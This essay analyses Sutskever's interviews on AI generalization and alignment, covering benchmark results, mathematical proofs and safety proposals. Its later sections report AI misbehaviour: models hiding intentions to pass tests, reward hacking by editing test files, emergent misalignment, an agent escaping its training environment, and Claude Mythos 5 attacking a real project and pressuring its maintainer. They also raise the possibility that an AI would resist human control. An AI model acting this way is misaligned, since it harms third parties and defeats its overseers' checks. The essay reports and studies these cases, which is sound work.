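Sutskever suspected that in people, emotions shape the value function. He had read about a man whose brain damage left him unable to feel emotion. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. His case resembles that of "Elliot", a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After losing brain tissue to a tumor and surgery, Elliot still had a normal IQ, but he made ruinous business decisions and felt little about them. Sutskever recalled the cause as a stroke or an accident, so he may have been thinking of another patient. Whichever patient he meant, the injury could have damaged planning as well as emotion, and we can't tell from one patient which loss caused the bad decisions.

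Sutskever conceded that anything a model can do with a value function, it can do without one, "just more slowly", so he regarded poor generalization as the more fundamental problem. The patient he described doesn't fit this very well, since the man's decisions were bad as well as slow. The concession seems to concern training, where a learner can make up for a missing value function with more attempts, while a person choosing an investment often has only one attempt.

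### The principle he would not name

When Patel pressed him on how people learn so well, Sutskever said that the human value function is very robust, apart from exceptions such as addiction. A teenage driver can tell immediately, without a teacher, how badly they are driving. Sutskever would not say how developers could train models to do the same, but he said human learning proves it is possible.

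In a comment under *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, the post's author called this secrecy "a bit lame". The author argued that a company can describe an idea in general terms without making it easy to copy, and that SSI may be hiding the fact that it has no great ideas that its rivals lack. The secrecy doesn't settle whether SSI has such ideas, because a company with a valuable idea would also keep quiet. The existence of people shows that efficient learning is possible, but it gives no reason to think that SSI is close to achieving it or that the solution is a single principle. Globes reported that by August 2026 outside experts were speculating that SSI's model updates its own parameters as it reads, but Sutskever had said nothing.

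### How models learn unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer than most evals to testing Sutskever's claim. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. People can solve every game, and the foundation recorded how many actions they needed.

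Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's early failure on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which seemed to support Sutskever's claim, came from forgetting rather than an inability to learn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did badly on the benchmark's games even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model got past the first level. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, and Sol solved all six levels. Sol had been losing its reasoning between moves, which would also have made the game hard for a person.

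In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, a newer model, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives more recent scores for three other models. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it selects, while the provider's setup also preserves its reasoning between moves.

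| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models generalize "dramatically" worse than people, at least after training. Astra learned new rules from less experience than a typical person needed. Sutskever could answer that it had first read more text than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes, and that its developers might have trained it on similar games, which is his point about evals. The number of actions also doesn't measure how much computation each one took. ARC Prize put the cost of Astra's best run at about $19,000.

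The fairer comparison depends on what pre-training corresponds to in people. If it stands in for evolution and childhood, we should compare a person and a model from the moment they meet a new task, and on these games the best models now do at least as well as people. If it counts as study, people are still far more efficient. Sutskever saw some similarity between pre-training and both evolution and childhood, but did not think it had a true human counterpart.

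Huge amounts of training may not always be necessary. Faisal reports that a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The top score on the test's private leaderboard rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

### Proofs of open problems

The biggest surprise has been in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important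 open problems. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. FrontierMath, an eval of very hard problems with checkable answers, tests the first of these abilities. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on it for the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September of that year. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that forecasters' median prediction for the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score of 40.7%.

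The gap that Todd expected was small, which counts against the more pessimistic reading of the two students. A model that has practiced on problems with known answers can solve problems that no one had solved. However, mathematics is unusually well suited to RL because a computer can check so much of the work. Success in mathematics doesn't show that the same training improves a model's judgment about, say, which product a company should build.

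The proofs also show that models are highly able, not that they learn efficiently. A model may need a million worked examples to learn what a graduate student learns from fifty, and still prove more theorems. So Sutskever's claim about learning could be true but matter less and less for mathematics.

The proofs also don't settle his 2023 claim about next-token prediction. AI has now surpassed people in a straightforward sense, but Todd credits RL, extra computing at run time and better agent software as well as pre-training. To test next-token prediction alone, researchers would have to see whether a model with only pre-training could simulate a mathematician more capable than any in its training data.

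### Revenue and the wider economy

The economic gap has narrowed since the second interview. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Customers wouldn't pay that much for systems that only did well on tests.

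On the other hand, $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and Todd finds no large effect yet on GDP or employment. Poor generalization might partly explain this, as might the unreliability that Sutskever worried about in 2023. But firms also take years to reorganize around a new technology, and would need that time even if models learned exactly as people do. Sutskever told Patel that strong economic forces would spread AI through the economy and that people would feel its impact "very strongly".

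## What superintelligence should be and how to make it safe

In 2023 Sutskever treated alignment mainly as checking a model before its release. By 2025 he was also asking what a superintelligence should care about, and he expected it to keep learning after release.

### Checking a model from several sides

In the first interview, Sutskever told Patel that he expected developers to check a model's safety with a combination of approaches instead of a single mathematical test. They would use a lot of compute to look for mismatches between the behavior they taught the model and the behavior it shows. They would also examine how the network works internally. The more capable the model, the more confident they would need to be before releasing it.

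Sutskever said that each approach reduces the probability of misalignment. How much they reduce it together depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, one dangerous model in 1,000 will pass all three. But Sutskever also warned about models that misrepresent their intentions. A model that can recognize a test and hide its intentions may pass all three for the same reason, in which case as many as one dangerous model in ten could pass.

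Researchers might catch such a model by looking inside its network. Sutskever expected the eventual solution to be a small, well-understood neural network that studies a large one nobody understands. But the small network would have to recognize plans it could not have come up with itself. His team at OpenAI studied a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as able as GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, though it was not trying to deceive the weaker model.

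Patel also asked what result would deserve a billion-dollar alignment prize. Sutskever had been thinking about this but had no criterion. He suggested waiting up to five years and then rewarding whatever had turned out to be the main result.

### A superintelligence that has to learn its job

The system Sutskever described to Patel in 2025 resembles "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first but could learn every job, and people would send it off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

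A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built*, objects that Sutskever talks about this learner without any theory of how to build it. That is fair, and he admits that nobody knows how. But his description is specific enough to draw conclusions from.

Patel pointed out that copies of one model could learn every job at once and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The model might become superintelligent this way without improving its own design. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, with the fastest growth in countries with friendlier rules.

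Patel also worried that the first company with such a learner would take most of the gains. Sutskever expected rivals to catch up and specialize, because a company that had used a huge amount of compute to master litigation, say, would be hard to displace. Patel replied that one company could assign a copy of its learner to each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a "strong intuition" that things would go differently. He gave little reason for the intuition, so Patel's argument is stronger.

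Continual learning would also make the checks of 2023 less useful. A company might test a model in March and release it in April. By June the model would have learned from thousands of workplaces, and the test results would no longer describe it. Learning new things can also damage old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model that learns accounting on the job might become less likely to refuse to help with fraud. Developers would have to keep testing throughout deployment, and perhaps test copies separately.

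### The rumors about SSI's first model

In August 2026 rumors spread that SSI had built something like this. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* ("Is Ilya's new model coming?", 2026) describes how they spread. Early that month SSI investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that has also backed SSI, then wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name it. Later that day Andrew Curran, who covers AI news, shared what he called unverified rumors that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

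Globes also cited a post by an unnamed University of Toronto researcher, who said that a model from an anonymous company knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years. A model could do that with a good search tool, without learning anything in Sutskever's sense. None of these people published a test result, and only Baker named SSI. 机器之心 noted that the speculation centered on continual learning largely because Sutskever had discussed it in public. The reports remain rumor, with no sign of a release or a denial by early December.

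### From the straight shot to gradual release

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot at superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." The argument in favor is that by staying out of the market until it is ready, SSI can avoid the "rat race" that forces companies to make difficult trade-offs. He said the plan might change because building a superintelligence might take a long time, and because he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it.

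Over the previous year, that second reason had become more important to him. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it. He compared the problem to imagining being old and frail, which people can discuss but soon stop feeling. He thought most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either.

Patel argued that releasing systems also makes them safer. Airplanes crash less often than they used to, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever answered that even a developer who went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the only question was what to release first.

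After a plane crash, engineers are still around to study what went wrong, but if an AI can outwit its operators, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Gradual release therefore works only if early systems, which people can still stop, fail in the same ways as later ones. An AI that learns very fast might leave little time between those two stages. Gradual release would also expose SSI to the commercial pressure that its founders had promised to keep away from safety work, and Sutskever did not say how the company would resist it.

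### The case for an AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient beings are those that can have experiences, such as pleasure and pain. He said there was a case that this would be easier than making an AI care about humans alone:

1. The AI will itself be sentient.
2. A mind models others with the circuits it uses to model itself, because that is the most efficient way to do it.
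3. Empathy emerges from this sharing, as human empathy for animals suggests.
4. So care for sentient life in general should come more easily to an AI than care for one species.

He gave no argument for the first premise, and researchers have no accepted test for sentience in AI. A model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. But the argument might work even if the AI isn't sentient, as long as it represents other beings as similar to itself.

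The second premise is plausible, and researchers can test something like it. Mirror neurons, which Sutskever mentioned, fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same, although neuroscientists dispute how much they have to do with human empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues trained language models to process text about themselves and text about others more alike. In their test, a burglar asks which room holds the more valuable object. After the training, one small model's deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%. This shows that training can increase the overlap and that doing so can change behavior, but also that the overlap the model already had did not keep it honest. Honesty in this test is also weak evidence of caring, since an honest answer helps the burglar steal.

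The third premise is the weakest. A con artist also needs a good model of the victim's mind. People can empathize with animals, yet they slaughter about 80 billion land animals a year for food. Sutskever conceded that human empathy for animals might not be big enough. If empathy comes from similarity, an AI might feel more for other AIs than for people.

Patel's objection would stand even if all the premises were true. He said that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, numbering in the trillions or quadrillions. With ten billion people and ten trillion AIs, people would be 0.1% of the total. An AI that cared equally about every sentient being could reasonably give most resources to other AIs. Sutskever replied, "It's possible it's not the best criterion." He still thought that care for sentient life had merit and belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. Later he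 said that a very powerful system that cared for sentient life single-mindedly might produce results "we might not like".

Sutskever thought things could go well "at least for quite some time" if the first several very powerful systems cared for humanity or sentient life. That would be hard for the companies to achieve. If each of ten systems independently had a 95% chance of caring in this way, the chance that all ten would is about 60%.

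The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* (December 2025), found Sutskever's thinking about alignment still fairly shallow in key ways. He credited Sutskever with important insights and with knowing he had a problem, but saw little plan beyond showing people the AI early and hoping for the best. That is harsh but mostly accurate, at least for what Sutskever said in public. Mowshowitz has since criticized another alignment proposal in *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, arguing that plans fail if they need everyone to adopt the better technique. The same objection applies to Sutskever's hope for the first several systems.

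Other companies have a different aim. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems that are "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". An AI that cared for sentient life might resist such control if it thought people were mistreating animals or other AIs.

### How evolution made people care about one another

Sutskever was puzzled by how evolution gives people abstract desires, such as wanting others to think well of them. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because the genome can connect smell sensors to the brain's reward system. There is no sensor for social standing, so the brain has to work it out from a great deal of information, yet nearly everyone cares about it.

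Sutskever offered and then rejected a guess that the genome might specify a location in the brain and make people care about whatever activity happens there. This seemed possible because brain regions sit in roughly the same place in everyone. But some children lose half of their brain to surgery, and the regions that were there move to the other half, so the desires evidently don't depend on a fixed location.

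Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, had proposed an answer a year earlier in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In his theory, the genome builds crude detectors for things like faces and voices into older parts of the brain. Other circuits then learn which patterns of thought tend to accompany the detectors' signals, wherever in the cortex those patterns occur. Eventually, just thinking about a person can set off the innate reaction. The genome doesn't need to specify where the concept of a person is stored, so the objection that ruled out Sutskever's guess does not apply.

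Byrnes thinks that the brain briefly simulates another person's feelings, and that innate circuits turn the result into compassion for a friend or spite toward an enemy. He calls this a sketch, and much of it is untested. If he is right, it counts against the third premise above, because such empathy would not by itself make an AI kind. Its developers would also have to build in the right reaction, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

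### Limits on power and other proposals

Sutskever also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he was not sure how to impose one. In May 2023, he, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already suggested in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that companies might agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but said they didn't know how to design a process for this.

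Altman and Brockman returned to the idea on November 30, 2026. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. Passing each limit would require proof of enough safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

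A cap based on perplexity would not reliably limit a model's capabilities because, as Sutskever said in 2023, the link between predicting words and reasoning is complicated. For example, the settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 would have left its perplexity the same, because the model itself had not changed.

He also suggested not building a reinforcement learning agent "in the usual sense". People chase a reward, tire of it and move on to another, which stops most of them from pursuing one aim regardless of the consequences. An AI that tired of its rewards in the same way might be safer. But giving an AI a limited goal does not guarantee that it will limit its actions. An AI whose goal is just 100 paper clips might still gather resources to raise its certainty of having them from 99% to 99.9%.

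In both interviews Sutskever discussed the possibility of people becoming part AI. In 2023 he called it "very tempting" as a way for people to expand their minds and help solve society's hardest problems. In 2025 he said he didn't like the idea but saw it as an answer to a political problem. He imagined everyone having an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests and sends them a short report. The person replies "keep it up" and no longer takes part. He argued that a good enough brain implant would let people understand whatever the AI understood and so stay involved. But neurons are slow, and an AI might make thousands of decisions before its owner had followed one. The implant might also let the AI influence its owner.

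### Whether misalignment is a failure to generalize

Sutskever's most interesting suggestion links alignment to unreliable generalization, which he sees as the main technical problem in current models. He said that a model's ability to learn human values is fragile, as is its ability to act on them, and he asked whether both were examples of unreliable generalization. If they are, making generalization reliable might solve much of the alignment problem.

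Some failures fit this well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin in new levels, the agent still ran skillfully to the end but often ignored the coin, which they had meant it to collect.

Research on emergent misalignment is harder to fit in. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have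 learned from the examples to be the sort of assistant that harms people, and this unwanted lesson generalized far beyond programming.

The effect can also work in reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to make such a model behave well again.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", about a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

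So the model's knowledge of right and wrong had carried over to the new situation but had little effect on what it did. This looks more like a failure to act on values than a failure to learn them, to use Sutskever's two kinds of fragility. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, so it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also included more statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

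Better generalization would not fix a bad training signal. If a model earns full marks by editing the test file, as in the earlier sorting example, training rewards it for cheating. A model that generalizes poorly might cheat only on similar sorting tasks, while one that generalizes well might cheat on every kind of task, having learned that its developers reward cheating. Sutskever acknowledged that nobody could yet say what would happen if models generalized much better.

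### His predictions about companies and governments

In 2025, Sutskever predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety, AI companies would become "much more paranoid", and governments and the public would want to do something.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Sutskever cited this as a small first step toward cooperation. The November 2026 proposal would go much further if adopted, but Constantin points out that it does not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

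Competition has also continued. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered it alongside new models from SpaceXAI and Meta. Companies can cooperate on safety while racing to release products, but the race leaves them less time to act on what they learn.

The prediction about paranoia has held up best at OpenAI. The company shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". However, it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Sutskever thought AI's mistakes keep it from feeling powerful, but in this case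 a failure seems to have made the company more cautious.

Governments have acted too, most directly in the United States. Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. In AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, though this doesn't show that they want a particular law.

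In December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed in September, so they are not legally binding.
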